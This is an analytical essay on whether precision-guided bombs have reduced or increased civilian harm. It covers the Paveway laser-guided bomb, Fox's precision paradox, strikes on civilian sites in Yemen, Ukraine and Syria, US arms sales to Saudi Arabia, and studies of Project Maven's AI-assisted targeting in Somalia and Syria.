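Texas Instruments, the American electronics company, developed the bomb that began this change. The journalist Jeffrey Stern tells its history in the book *The Warhead* (2026). In *How This Precision Weapon Reengineered Modern War*, an interview with the website War on the Rocks, Stern (2026) describes its builders as engineers with a puzzle to solve, who also wanted to protect both pilots and civilians. Weldon Word, who led the programme, tried to work out what the military would need before the military knew it.

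To guide the bomb, called Paveway, someone points a laser at the target. A sensor in the bomb's nose detects the reflection, and the bomb corrects its path as it falls. It was cheap and easy to use, but cloud or dust could block the laser.

American pilots in Vietnam needed a more accurate bomb partly because their own government restricted what they could attack. It feared that killing Soviet or Chinese advisers would widen the war, so it limited attacks on the airfields and missile sites where they might be working. Pilots therefore had to fight enemy jets in the air that they could have destroyed on the ground. In the Carnegie Endowment podcast *How Smart Bombs Enable Dumb Wars* (Bateman and Stern, 2026), Stern says that the Paveway guided bomb solved a political problem as much as a tactical one. A pilot could release it from farther away, and it was less likely to kill an adviser in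 the next building.

The laser-guided bomb worked very well as a weapon. Hallion gives accuracy figures of 400 feet for unguided bombs in Vietnam and less than 20 feet for the first laser-guided ones, which implies at least a 20-fold improvement. Stern says it was more than 30-fold. The Americans had lost dozens of aircraft over seven years attacking the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam. A small force of Phantom jets brought it down with laser-guided bombs on 13 May 1972, but the United States still lost the war.

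Later presidents used guided bombs to attack countries without sending an army. Ronald Reagan ordered the 1986 air raid on Libya in response to the bombing of a Berlin nightclub. According to Stern, many people in the White House did not know the raid was coming. A government that has to move battalions into position cannot easily keep such a secret. Stern thinks accurate bombs gave a president and a few advisers more freedom to start a fight on their own. In *‘The Warhead’ with Jeffery Stern* (Voss, Stern and Patja, 2026), he also discusses what limited wars have meant for the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law by which Congress tried to keep presidents from waging war without its consent.

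The National Interest's *America’s Ultimate Weapon of War* (2014) presents Kosovo as the clearest case of accurate weapons making intervention more likely. NATO probably would not have intervened there in 1999 without weapons that could damage Serbia's military and economy while killing relatively few civilians. The article makes a similar point about American drone campaigns in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen. But it also offers a rival explanation, that the Soviet Union's collapse left no superpower to deter intervention. It attributes the 2003 invasion of Iraq mainly to other causes, so accuracy explains small air campaigns better than it explains invasions.

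Stern concludes that Paveway caused as much devastation as it prevented, and possibly more, though he concedes this is hard to prove. One of his main examples is weak. About 9 per cent of the bombs dropped on Iraq in 1991 were guided, compared with almost 70 per cent in 2003, yet Stern says the second war killed more people than the atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki combined. In the War on the Rocks interview he attributes those deaths to the bombing, but in the podcast to the first six months or year of the whole conflict. A total for the whole conflict includes people killed by ground troops and insurgents, so it doesn't measure the effect of guided bombs.

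Conetta (2017), in *‘Precision warfare’*, judges guided weapons by the 160,000 people who died in the war in Afghanistan and the 300,000 who died in Iraq. That is fair only if the United States would have stayed out of those wars without such weapons, which is doubtful for Afghanistan after the attacks of September 2001.

### What the public will accept

James Acton, in *Cyber Weapons and Precision-Guided Munitions* (2017), says that guided weapons make it politically easier for leaders to begin a campaign and slow the loss of public support once it is under way. His reasons are that the weapons kill fewer bystanders and, because they work from a distance, put fewer of the attacker's own people at risk.

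The claim about leaders is well supported. Before the 1991 war, commentators expected carpet bombing of Baghdad and illustrated their reports with film of ruined German cities. Hallion recounts that coalition leaders were comfortable with bombing targets deep inside cities once they were satisfied that the accuracy claims were realistic.

Acton asserts his claim about the public without experimental evidence. Opinion polls on real wars can't easily test it, because nobody sees the same war with and without guided weapons. Researchers could instead run a survey experiment in which they describe one planned strike to two randomly chosen groups, promise only one group that the strike will be precise, and compare approval rates. They would also need to tell some people in each group that the strike had killed civilians, because a promise that wins support beforehand might increase anger afterwards.

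Deaths from an accurate strike may cause more anger than deaths from a stray bomb. During the Gulf War, American aircraft accurately bombed the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad, which planners had identified as a command post, and killed several hundred people sheltering inside. The reaction stopped the strategic bombing of the city for ten days. The National Interest suggests that people could once regard a stray bomb on a school as a tragic accident, while a guided missile that destroys a home full of refugees seems deliberate.

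### More targets pass the legal test

Accuracy can also turn an unlawful attack into a lawful one, because the proportionality test depends on the civilian harm that the attacker expects. Suppose a militia has put a radio relay on the roof of an apartment block. An attack with unguided bombs that planners expect to kill 40 residents would very probably be unlawful, but a commander may be able to approve a small guided bomb that they expect to kill two. Greater accuracy can therefore endanger residents of a building that a law-abiding attacker would otherwise probably not have struck.

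Commanders apply the test to each attack separately. Fifty attacks like this one could each pass it, even though planners would expect them to kill 100 people in total.

A lower estimate of civilian harm may also change who makes the decision. Blum (2019), in *The Paradox of Power*, explains that American officers need approval from higher up the chain of command as expected civilian harm rises. If a more accurate bomb brings the estimate below a limit, such as the 30 civilian casualties used in Iraq in 2003, a more junior officer can approve the strike, and probably sooner.

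The standard for acceptable harm has also become stricter, which tends to reduce the number of lawful targets. Schmitt observes that as weapons become more precise, interpretations of the law require more of attackers. Acton agrees that the world now judges militaries with advanced weapons more severely. Two civilian deaths from a strike on a radio relay might have seemed acceptable in 1991 but seem excessive today. If standards tighten as quickly as estimates of civilian deaths fall, the number of lawful targets need not grow. During a campaign, though, it is mostly the attacker's own commanders and lawyers who decide how strict to be.

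### Strikes multiplied by harm

Total harm to civilians is the number of strikes multiplied by the average harm per strike. If greater accuracy halves the harm per strike but the number of strikes triples, total harm rises by half. When harm per strike falls to a tenth, total harm rises only if the attacker carries out more than ten times as many strikes.

The average number of civilians killed per strike can mislead, because attacks on the additional targets may be more dangerous to civilians than attacks on the old ones. Conetta thinks air forces lose some of the safety they gain from accuracy when they attack places they would previously have avoided. In an invented example, an air force used to carry out 100 strikes that killed ten civilians each, or 1,000 in all. With guided bombs, it attacks the same 100 targets and kills two civilians each time, or 200. It also attacks 150 new targets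 closer to people's homes and kills six each time, or 900. The air force could truthfully announce that it had more than halved civilian deaths per strike, from 10 to 4.4, even though the total had risen to 1,100.

Guidance does not reduce a bomb's blast, so harm per strike also depends on the bomb's size. According to Conetta, a 2,000-pound bomb kills, destroys or severely damages almost everything within 35 metres, and a 500-pound bomb within 20 metres. He compares a guided bomb to a well-aimed shotgun, because much of its success comes from the size of the area it destroys. A bomb with a CEP of 6 metres almost always lands within 20 metres of its aim point, so a 500-pound bomb is often enough where a less accurate air force would have used a 2,000-pound one. If the commander chooses the smaller bomb, the area of severe destruction shrinks by about two-thirds, which reduces the danger to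 people nearby.

Accuracy reduces total harm when it has little effect on the number of strikes. American commanders would have kept attacking the Thanh Hoa bridge without Paveway bombs, so destroying it sooner with them meant fewer bombs fell on the surrounding area. The same applies when a shortage of aircraft or a political limit restricts the number of strikes, or when guided bombs replace artillery that would have shelled a town. NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia had a limited aim and relied heavily on guided weapons, and Hallion knew of no civilian losses from it. Stern is also more sympathetic to strikes in the Balkans, which had a clear diplomatic goal and an end.

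The opposite extreme is a long campaign with a steady supply of new targets. Jon Bateman, who hosts the Carnegie podcast, argues that heavy enough use of accurate weapons can destroy as much as inaccurate ones would, or more. He points to Gaza, where Israel says it attacks precisely on the basis of specific intelligence and where satellite pictures show that most homes and schools are in ruins. By Conetta's count, the United States used more than 70,000 bombs in Afghanistan and more than 150,000 in Iraq and Syria between 2001 and 2020.

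### Fox's precision paradox

Amos Fox, a doctoral student at the University of Reading, argued in 2024 that guided weapons also lead to more strikes on each target. He calls this the precision paradox. It arises only when a strike hits its aim point but does not achieve its purpose. The attacker then strikes again or sends in ground troops, and each new attack kills more civilians and destroys more of their property.

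If each strike independently has a 25 per cent chance of achieving its purpose, the attacker will need four strikes on average to succeed. Even a bomb that hits its aim point 95 per cent of the time may have a success rate that low if the people it is meant to kill keep moving.

Fox's best example is Mosul, the Iraqi city that a coalition of Iraqi and American-led forces took back from Islamic State between October 2016 and July 2017. The group's fighters dug tunnels between buildings. When a guided bomb hit their position, survivors moved to another building, and the coalition had to find and bomb them again. The battle destroyed more than 40,000 homes. The US Department of Defense put civilian deaths at between 320 and 1,400, while several non-governmental organisations put them at 10,000 to 11,000.

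An attacker who can't tell that a strike has worked may well order another that isn't needed. In 1991, according to Acton, a bomb that wrecked the inside of a hardened building often left only a small hole in the roof, so analysts looking at pictures from above tended to underestimate the damage.

When Iraqi troops in Mosul were reluctant to advance, coalition aircraft carried out "morale strikes" on unimportant objects to show the troops they had air support. These strikes made sense only because one aircraft with a guided bomb was enough; few commanders would have sent dozens of bombers to encourage troops.

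Fox's other examples fit his argument less well. One is the failed attempt to kill Iraq's leaders from the air in 2003. All 13 men the United States targeted survived, but more than 100 bystanders died. The Americans bombed a farm where intelligence had wrongly placed Saddam Hussein. Ali Hassan al-Majid, known as Chemical Ali, was at home when two satellite-guided bombs hit the house, and he survived. Fox's phrase "accurate but ineffective" covers both failures, though better information could have prevented only the first.

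The humanitarian case for guided weapons rests on a comparison with earlier wars. Hallion notes that a single air raid in the Second World War could kill tens of thousands of people without much moral outcry. Blum argues that liberal democracies now do much less immediate harm to civilians than they used to, and credits law and social norms as well as technology. She says her study is not empirical and does not count bodies, and she acknowledges claims that recent American wars killed far more civilians than the official figures show.

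Most of Fox's evidence compares guided weapons with what their supporters promised, not with unguided weapons, so he does not refute this case. A fighter who escapes a guided bomb through a tunnel could also escape unguided ones, and the attacker would have dropped many more of those on the street above. Fox also says that guided and unguided campaigns cause comparable destruction, but he admits that nobody can refight Mosul with unguided bombs to check. He calls the paradox a rule of thumb that can't be confirmed with numbers. He names other causes of the destruction, including Islamic State's use of civilians as human shields, and accepts that guided weapons are more likely to spare civilians in counterterrorism than in conventional war.

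Fox's argument is much stronger against the promise of a quick and clean victory. The battle for Raqqa, the Islamic State stronghold in Syria, lasted five months in 2017 and destroyed 14 of the city's 24 neighbourhoods. The United States kept most of its troops out and relied on air power and local allies. The research organisation RAND, which Fox quotes, concluded that this choice shifted risk from American soldiers to the people of Raqqa.

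Blum and Fox can both be right. Blum thinks international law has restrained how democracies fight much more than it has stopped them from going to war, so each attack may kill fewer civilians while the number of attacks goes up. Fox warns the officers who forecast the harm that if they expect to need four strikes to drive fighters out of a block of flats, an estimate for the first strike alone could leave out most of the people the attack will kill.

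## When has precision been used against civilian sites?

A guided bomb can hit a hospital as easily as a barracks. In most of the failures described so far, the attacker misidentified a target or underestimated the harm. In other cases, the attacker knew a site was civilian and bombed it anyway, or ordered the strike without trying to find out.

In *A New Autocratic Way of War?*, Bales and Mutschler (2025) argue that autocracies use accurate weapons to deliberately attack civilians and the infrastructure they depend on. They reason that an autocrat who controls the media and faces no real election meets little political backlash at home for killing civilians abroad, while a democratic leader may lose support for the war or even lose office. In a shorter essay, *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point*, they describe a Russian cruise missile destroying a substation in the Ukrainian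 city of Mykolaiv, which leaves the surrounding apartment blocks standing but their residents without heat, light or water.

### Seven years of air raids on Yemen

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates began bombing Yemen in March 2015 to drive back the Houthis, an armed movement with Iranian support that had seized the capital, Sanaa. The Yemen Data Project, a non-profit group that monitors the air war, counted 25,054 air raids before a ceasefire in April 2022. *Zooming in on the Yemen War* (Bales, Heinze and Mutschler, 2023) cites the project's totals of 8,983 civilians killed and 10,243 injured.

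Bales and Mutschler write that more than a third of the raids hit civilian sites, such as farms, markets, fishing boats and hospitals, and that 39 per cent of the targets could not be identified. The 2023 paper, which uses the same data, gives 30 per cent for civilian sites, possibly because it categorises targets differently. Even using the lower figure, about half of the raids with a known target hit a civilian site. The share for all raids could be between 30 and 69 per cent, depending on what the unidentified targets were.

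These percentages depend on how the Yemen Data Project classifies targets. According to its *Methodology*, researchers record a site's original use, so a school counts as a school even if fighters had moved into it. They make no judgement about why the coalition bombed it. The data therefore measure how often bombs fell on places built for civilians, not how often the coalition broke the law.

A raid includes all the strikes on one location within about an hour, so it may mean one strike or several dozen. Estimates of individual strikes in the first four years range from 19,511 to 45,563. The researchers work from news reports, social media, local records and human rights groups. When accounts of a raid differ, they record the lowest number of casualties unless a human rights group on the ground has verified another, so the true totals are probably higher.

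Evidence of intent has to come from other sources. Bales and colleagues accept that inexperienced pilots, poor reconnaissance and badly chosen targets explain some of the raids. But they also count more than 2,000 strikes on farming, food and drinking water, which made food the coalition's third most frequent type of target, after military installations and residential areas. They conclude that the coalition meant to make the economy and public services collapse where the Houthis ruled.

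Repeated strikes also suggest that the coalition meant to destroy its targets. The Yemeni Archive, a group that collects and verifies footage of the war, found that air strikes hit more than 130 bridges between 2015 and 2019, according to MyJoyOnline. In several cases, aircraft returned hours later and struck the same bridge again. An army can have a lawful reason to destroy a bridge if the enemy moves troops across it, but a military reason for bombing a well is much harder to find.

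Other strikes look more like indifference than strategy. The Intercept (2018) quotes a document about an evening in May when Saudi officers watching drone video noticed a family's tents. They had no other intelligence about the place. The general in charge was not in the operations centre, so the duty officers described the tents to him in two phone calls, and he ordered the strike. Less than 50 minutes after the first sighting, an aircraft hit the tents with a 500-pound American-made guided bomb, though nobody had established who was inside.

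### Did guided bombs make wells worth attacking?

Bales and Mutschler claim that Saudi and Emirati commanders would have thought it wasteful to carpet-bomb most of these civilian sites with unguided weapons, and that guided bombs made the attacks cost-efficient. Similarly, a small fuel store becomes worth attacking when the attack takes two bombs instead of hundreds.

The claim is more convincing for small sites than for large ones. With a CEP of 100 metres, an air force would need 333 unguided bombs for a 90 per cent chance of hitting a well, the same number as for the fuel store. It would need only 14 for the same chance of landing one within 50 metres of the middle of a market. Four aircraft could carry that many, so a commander willing to bomb a market could have done so without guided bombs.

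The raid data can't settle the question because the fields listed in the Yemen Data Project's *Saudi Air War 2015-2022* do not include weapon type. The Washington Institute noted in the first months of the war that the coalition had dropped many guided bombs, but also unguided bombs and cluster munitions, some of them in urban areas. If the coalition destroyed most of the farms with unguided bombs, the claim about cost is wrong for farms. Investigators could find out by matching bomb fragments to a random sample of raids, which would keep the best-documented attacks from dominating.

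### Selling guided bombs to protect civilians

The United States supplied many of the guided bombs, and American officials argued that these would help the coalition avoid civilians. A guided bomb aimed at an arms depot is less likely to hit the house next door, but its accuracy does not protect people in a tent that the coalition has chosen as its target.

In October 2016 the coalition bombed a funeral hall and killed more than 140 people. The White House ordered a review and in December halted planned sales of guided munitions. PBS reported that the White House also cut back some intelligence-sharing and wanted to change the training it gave the Saudi air force. Other military aid continued. The International Crisis Group thinks senior officials had been under the "illusion" that American involvement could make the coalition more humane. It also thinks they had no realistic plan for achieving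 this or for responding if it failed.

The halt lasted about five months. Reuters' *Weighing arms sale, US seeks Saudi pledge on Yemen civilian casualties* (2017) reports that the new Trump administration asked Saudi Arabia in April to promise better targeting procedures. On 19 May the administration notified Congress of a sale worth about $510 million, according to the Forum on the Arms Trade's *Senate Vote on Precision-Guided Munition Sale to Saudi Arabia*. The State Department said the weapons could improve Saudi targeting. Opponents in the Senate narrowly failed to block the sale.

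The strikes that followed give this argument little support. The bombing of the tents came a year after the sale resumed. Bales and colleagues find that attacks on civilian targets fell sharply, but the decline began 17 months after the sale resumed, following the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018. They attribute the decline to the attention the murder drew to Saudi conduct.

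In May 2019 the Trump administration used an emergency power to push through more than 20 major arms sales that Congress had held up, as DAWN's *Reflections on the End of a Pause* recounts. The State Department later said it had first put in place a strategy to reduce civilian casualties, according to the Deccan Herald's *War crimes risk grows for US over Saudi Arabian strikes in Yemen*. Joe Biden stopped sales of air-to-ground munitions to Saudi Arabia in early 2021 and allowed them again in August 2024.

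The coalition kept bombing during Biden's halt on arms sales, carrying out 779 air strikes in the first three months of 2022. An air force with stored bombs and working aircraft can fight for a long time without new deliveries. *Saudi-led airstrikes in Yemen have been called war crimes* (Lee, Kelly and Mirza, 2022) reports that more than 150 strikes early that year hit civilian targets, including homes and hospitals. It also found that the United States had supported most of the squadrons in the air campaign.

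The war in Yemen resumed in July 2026. On 13 July, Yemeni government forces and the Saudi-led coalition bombed Sanaa airport. The government said the attack was meant to stop an Iranian airliner from landing. At least three munitions struck the only working runway, according to Human Rights Watch's *Strikes Endangering Civilians in Yemen and Saudi Arabia* (2026). Hours later, the Houthis attacked a Saudi airport with dozens of missiles and drones.

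Two days after the Sanaa strike, the State Department approved the sale to Saudi Arabia of up to 20,000 kits that turn unguided rockets into guided ones. Half were for ground targets, as DeCamp (2026) notes in *US Approves Nearly $2 Billion Arms Sale for Saudi Arabia*. This time the department gave the security of an important ally as its reason. In September it approved a further 10,004 guidance kits and matching bombs, about half of them 2,000-pounders. Zhang (2026) describes Senator Ed Markey's attempt to stop that sale in *Markey Moves to Block $5B US Bombs Sale to Saudi Arabia*.

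The UK Defence Journal notes that the September approval covers a possible sale, not a contract, so these bombs have probably not been used in the fighting so far. In November, Houthi media reported that Saudi strikes killed 27 people in a village near Sanaa and 11 in a residential building in the city of Al-Turba. Reuters could not verify the first report, and the second also comes from a Houthi account.

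### Ukraine's power grid

Russia has attacked Ukraine's electricity, heating and gas systems every autumn since 2022. On the night of 13 October 2026, missiles and drones significantly damaged 26 energy sites and left at least 600,000 people without power, according to President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, cited in *The War on the Grid* (Global Rift, 2026). In November, further strikes damaged equipment that crews were still repairing, as Mukhina (2026) reports in *Russia is trying to break Ukraine's power grid before winter*. Many of the power stations Russia has hit will stay offline until at least next summer, according to EconoTimes' *Russian Strikes Will Keep Many Ukrainian Power Plants Offline Into Next Summer* (2026). By 4 December, the grid operator had extended round-the-clock outages to most regions.

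Accuracy is useful against a power grid because a few small sites carry power to many people. Maxim Timchenko, head of the Ukrainian energy company DTEK, says that attacks on transmission lines and substations can interrupt supply even while power stations are running. An attacker who can reliably hit a transformer may not need to destroy the power station.

Russia defends the strikes by saying that the energy sites serve Ukraine's armed forces and arms industry. The argument has some basis, since a substation that supplies both a tank factory and a hospital is a dual-use object. But under Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it, in the circumstances at the time, offers a definite military advantage. An attacker has to establish this for each substation and can't treat the whole grid as one target just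 because some of the current reaches a factory.

A substation that passes this test still has to pass the proportionality test. An explosion at an unmanned substation may kill nobody, while the loss of power stops water pumps, heating and hospital equipment for days. If the attacker must count these foreseeable effects, many more of these strikes become unlawful. Breaking civilians' will to resist does not count as a military advantage, and the protocol separately forbids attacks whose main purpose is to terrorise them. Factories use electricity all year, so a campaign that begins each autumn suggests that the attacker means to exploit civilians' need for heat.

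Judges at the International Criminal Court have largely accepted this case, though only in issuing arrest warrants, which require much less proof than a conviction. In 2024 they issued warrants for four senior Russian military figures over strikes on Ukraine's power grid in the winter of 2022–23. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes were aimed at civilian objects and that, where a site may have been a military objective, the expected harm to civilians was clearly excessive.

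Even if a substation is a lawful target under the dual-use argument, the engineers who repair it are civilians. *Fix it, get hit again* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Ukraine's energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, accuses Russia of striking repair crews. Proving that Russia aims at the crews is harder, because a second strike aimed at the equipment would also kill them.

### Hospitals in Syria

In 2016 Amnesty International reported that Russian air attacks had hit six hospitals or medical facilities within three months in opposition-held areas of Syria. The Conversation notes that all six were direct hits and that Russia was advertising its use of precision weapons at the time. Six direct hits in three months are difficult to explain as mistakes about what the buildings were.

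Aid organisations could register a hospital's coordinates with the United Nations, which passed them to Russia, Turkey and the American-led coalition to try to protect it. When attacks on registered sites continued, the Secretary-General set up a board of inquiry in 2019 to examine several incidents in north-western Syria. The board found it "highly probable" that the Syrian government or its allies had carried out most of them, according to a summary the UN published in April 2020, which did not name Russia.

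An attacker can use such a list to avoid hospitals or to find them. A large hospital is easy to locate in other ways, so a strike on a registered one doesn't prove that the attacker took the coordinates from the list. But an attacker who had received the coordinates has little excuse for not knowing the site was a hospital. Palantir offers a search for schools and hospitals missing from the no-strike list, but this would have made no difference in Syria if the attackers already knew what they were bombing.

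### Does the political system decide?

Bales and Mutschler attribute restraint to political systems, not to precision, but technology also determines which attacks are possible. In late 2022 the Houthis used drones to attack two oil ports in southern Yemen and halted the government's oil exports. A movement without a modern air force could hardly have tried this ten years earlier.

Bales and colleagues' best evidence that political pressure matters comes from changes during the Yemen war. After Khashoggi's murder, attacks on civilian targets fell sharply while the total number of air strikes stayed similar. However, they say elsewhere in the paper that strikes had decreased since 2018, which would explain part of the fall. The two sides also agreed on a truce around the port of Hodeidah two months after the murder.

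In October 2021 the United Nations ended its investigation of abuses in Yemen, and the number of air raids rose. The coalition had another reason to bomb more in January 2022, when the Houthis attacked Abu Dhabi and Dubai, and the Emirates responded with many more strikes. If the 150 strikes on civilian targets early that year took place in the same three months as the 779 strikes in total, about a fifth of the strikes were on civilian targets. That is less than the share for the whole war, so the coalition would have been bombing more without concentrating more on civilian sites.

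Both episodes concern pressure from abroad. Bales and Mutschler themselves say that international scrutiny, rather than anger at home, restrained the coalition. Even an autocracy can apparently face consequences for civilian deaths, as long as foreign governments and journalists are watching.

The Yemen Data Project counted 339 American strikes on the Houthis between 15 March and 6 May 2025, which killed at least 238 civilians and injured 467. The strikes caused about 2.1 civilian casualties each, compared with about 0.8 per raid in the Saudi-led campaign, where a raid can include several strikes. One attack, on the fuel port of Ras Isa, caused a third of the American total, with 84 dead and 150 injured. According to *Trump’s Bombing Campaign in Yemen Killed 95 Civilians in One Week*, the American military justified the attack by saying that the Houthis profited from the fuel, and did not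 claim that the port was a military target.

Under Biden, a year of American and British strikes on the same enemy had killed 21 civilians. Accuracy had not got worse in the few weeks between the two campaigns, so the comparison supports Bales and Mutschler's view that technology does not decide the outcome. But the United States had not become an autocracy either, though its leadership and their instructions had changed. Drop Site News' *Pentagon May Have Drawn on Anonymous Social Media Accounts* reports that Pete Hegseth, the new defence secretary, had loosened restrictions meant to limit civilian casualties.

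Bales and Mutschler answer that democracies can change over time. They think sustained pressure on courts and other checks on the executive has made civilian harm less of a political problem in Trump's America. Human Rights Watch's *War Crimes Are No Longer Shameful. That Should Terrify You* (2026) offers some support, arguing that leaders responsible for war crimes used to plead ignorance or claim a mistake, but that American, Israeli and Iranian leaders now openly dismiss the law. A leader who feels no need to hide civilian deaths probably doesn't fear how voters will react to them.

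Bales and Mutschler give a similar answer on Gaza. Israel has elections, courts and a vocal public, and its military has bombed the homes of Hamas members as well as high-rises and public buildings that it calls "power targets". They note that V-Dem, a research project that scores political systems, has downgraded Israel from a liberal to an electoral democracy. They claim only that democratic erosion "may help explain" the harm, and grant that Hamas's use of dense urban terrain and the trauma of the October 2023 attack also matter.

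That reply risks making the thesis impossible to disprove, because a democracy that kills many civilians can always be described as a weakened one. V-Dem's scores reduce that risk, since other researchers produce them for other purposes. The timing fits the reply less well, because Israel destroyed high-rises in Gaza in 2014 and 2021, before the downgrade. Other democracies attacked civilian infrastructure when their institutions were under no unusual strain. The American-led coalition bombed Iraq's power stations in 1991, and NATO cut power to much of Serbia in 1999. A fair test would compare each country's score before a war with the targets it then chose, across many more wars than the handful that Bales and Mutschler discuss.

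The comparison between Yemen and Syria may point to a better explanation. Saudi and Emirati aircraft also took part in the American-led campaign against Islamic State in Syria, where they concentrated more on military targets. There they fought a different enemy, with less at stake for their own security, and they used American intelligence under American targeting rules and operational control. In Yemen the Americans provided bombs, training and support for most of the squadrons, but Saudi officers chose the targets.

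Bales and Mutschler therefore advise democracies to cooperate with such partners only if the democracies share targeting rules with them, place legal advisers with their forces and control the intelligence. They add that this works only while the partner depends on the democracies. In the war that resumed in 2026, the United States has reportedly refused to bomb the Houthis itself but has given Saudi Arabia intelligence, weapons and military advisers. For people in Yemen, whether those advisers can veto a target matters more than the accuracy of the new bombs.

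## Has AI-assisted targeting reduced civilian harm?

Supporters of target-selection tools argue that software can protect civilians where people fail to. A program can search every register of schools and hospitals before each strike, and it doesn't get tired after eight hours of drone video. It can also compare the latest satellite picture of a building with all the earlier ones and mark what has changed. An analyst could hardly do that for the thousands of buildings on a target list.

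Armed forces need help with targeting. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the founding director of Project Maven, says that targeting declined as a career while the American military spent two decades on counterterrorism. As early as 2017, he could barely find people to do the work, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

Albergotti (2026) makes a fuller case for the software in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, an article for the news site Semafor. He thinks AI would probably not have made the mistake that led to the bombing of the school in Minab, because an internet search or a closer look at satellite pictures could have revealed the school. Reuters found it in a scan of Iranian business listings. Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which sometimes cause horrific accidents but, in his view, far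 fewer deaths than human drivers.

These are good reasons to expect a benefit, but they are not measurements of one. Researchers can compare crashes per mile because they know how far each car has gone and whether a computer was driving, but armed forces publish no similar data for air strikes. When journalists asked Palantir about civilian deaths, a spokesperson replied that Maven's "superior technology" was critical to protecting civilians in war, but the published reply contains no figures. Albergotti also concedes that automation allows more strikes, so in the worst case it could repeat a deadly error many times.

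### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026 the monitoring group Airwars and the news site The Intercept published a study of American strikes in Somalia, where US forces have fought the armed group al-Shabaab for almost two decades. Maven's recognition software reached an airbase there in December 2017, according to Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), which relies on Katrina Manson's book. The study compares the two years before that date with the two years after. The first three rows below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the study, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The last row follows from the first two.

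| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the greater number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from more frequent bombing and 19 from deadlier strikes.

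The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the risk per strike had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four. The increase from 64 strikes to 153 is much too large to be chance. Shabibi concludes only that there is no evidence that the software reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

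The death counts depend on what Airwars accepts as a report. Its researchers work from official statements, news, social media, photographs and military documents. According to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020), they rate a claim of civilian harm as "fair" if at least two credible sources support it and US forces probably or certainly acted nearby on that date. The study seems to have included weaker claims too, since its minimum is 104 deaths over four years. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, which counts only claims rated fair or confirmed by the military, gives a minimum of 91 over nearly 19 years.

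A broader count can be more accurate, but it is also more sensitive to changes in reporting. If more Somalis posted about air strikes after 2017, the total would rise even if the bombing had not changed. The official count is no more reliable, since US forces admit to only five civilian deaths in the whole campaign.

### Looser rules came first

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, Barack Obama's 2013 rules had applied. According to Just Security, these required "near certainty" that an identified, high-value target was present. Commanders also needed near certainty that the strike would not harm civilians. The new directive is still secret. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) cites reports that it weakened the protection of civilians.

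Donald Bolduc, the general who led US special operations in Africa at the time, told The Intercept that the burden of proof for choosing a target "changed dramatically". His command then carried out strikes it would not have carried out before. He said any man of military age counted as a legitimate target if observers saw him with suspected al-Shabaab members in a place the United States classed as supportive of the group. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

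The yearly totals suggest that these changes mattered more than the software, at least at first. The Intercept counts 14 American air strikes in 2016, and the Council on Foreign Relations counts 35 in 2017 and 45 in 2018. The number therefore rose two and a half times in 2017, when Maven was present only in December, and then grew by roughly a third in each of the next two years, reaching 63 in 2019.

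The study's "before" period also includes those nine months under the looser rules, so the study doesn't compare strict rules without Maven to loose rules with it. Researchers could hold the rules constant by comparing the nine months before Maven's arrival with the nine months after. But each period would contain only about 30 strikes, too few to detect anything but a very large change.

Better data would not completely separate the effects of the software from those of the looser rules. Looser rules make more of the software's detections worth following up, and more detections give commanders more strikes to approve. Some of the additional deaths may not have happened without both.

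Somalia is also a poor guide to what Maven does today. Manson writes that the first models had a detection accuracy below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10. They may have done better in Somalia, because the developers first trained them on thousands of hours of drone video from there. Colin Carroll, who managed Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, and the military apparently tried its least mature software there while few people were watching.

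### The vehicle at Barisha

There is a specific account of what Maven contributed in one deadly attack. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most surveillance cameras were pointing at the compound. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a farm labourer named Barakat home after a day's work at an olive press.

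Maven's software detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed Barakat's two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but has never released the results. Shabibi (2026) points out in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that the public learned of the software's part only when Manson's book came out.

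The software correctly detected a vehicle on the road, as its developers intended. But detecting a vehicle is much easier than identifying the people in it. If the software had missed the vehicle too, the three men would probably have got home.

Better detection can protect civilians, for example by revealing a family's car beside a target while there is still time to wait. At Barisha, it drew attention to a car the commander would otherwise not have known about, during a raid that presumably left little time to identify the passengers. The effect of better detection on civilians depends on what commanders do about objects they can't identify.

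### "No way of knowing"

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on a US base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that Maven's computer vision had helped find the targets. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student standing a few metres away. The Pentagon sent his family a letter of condolence in January 2025 and later acknowledged one civilian casualty from that night's strikes.

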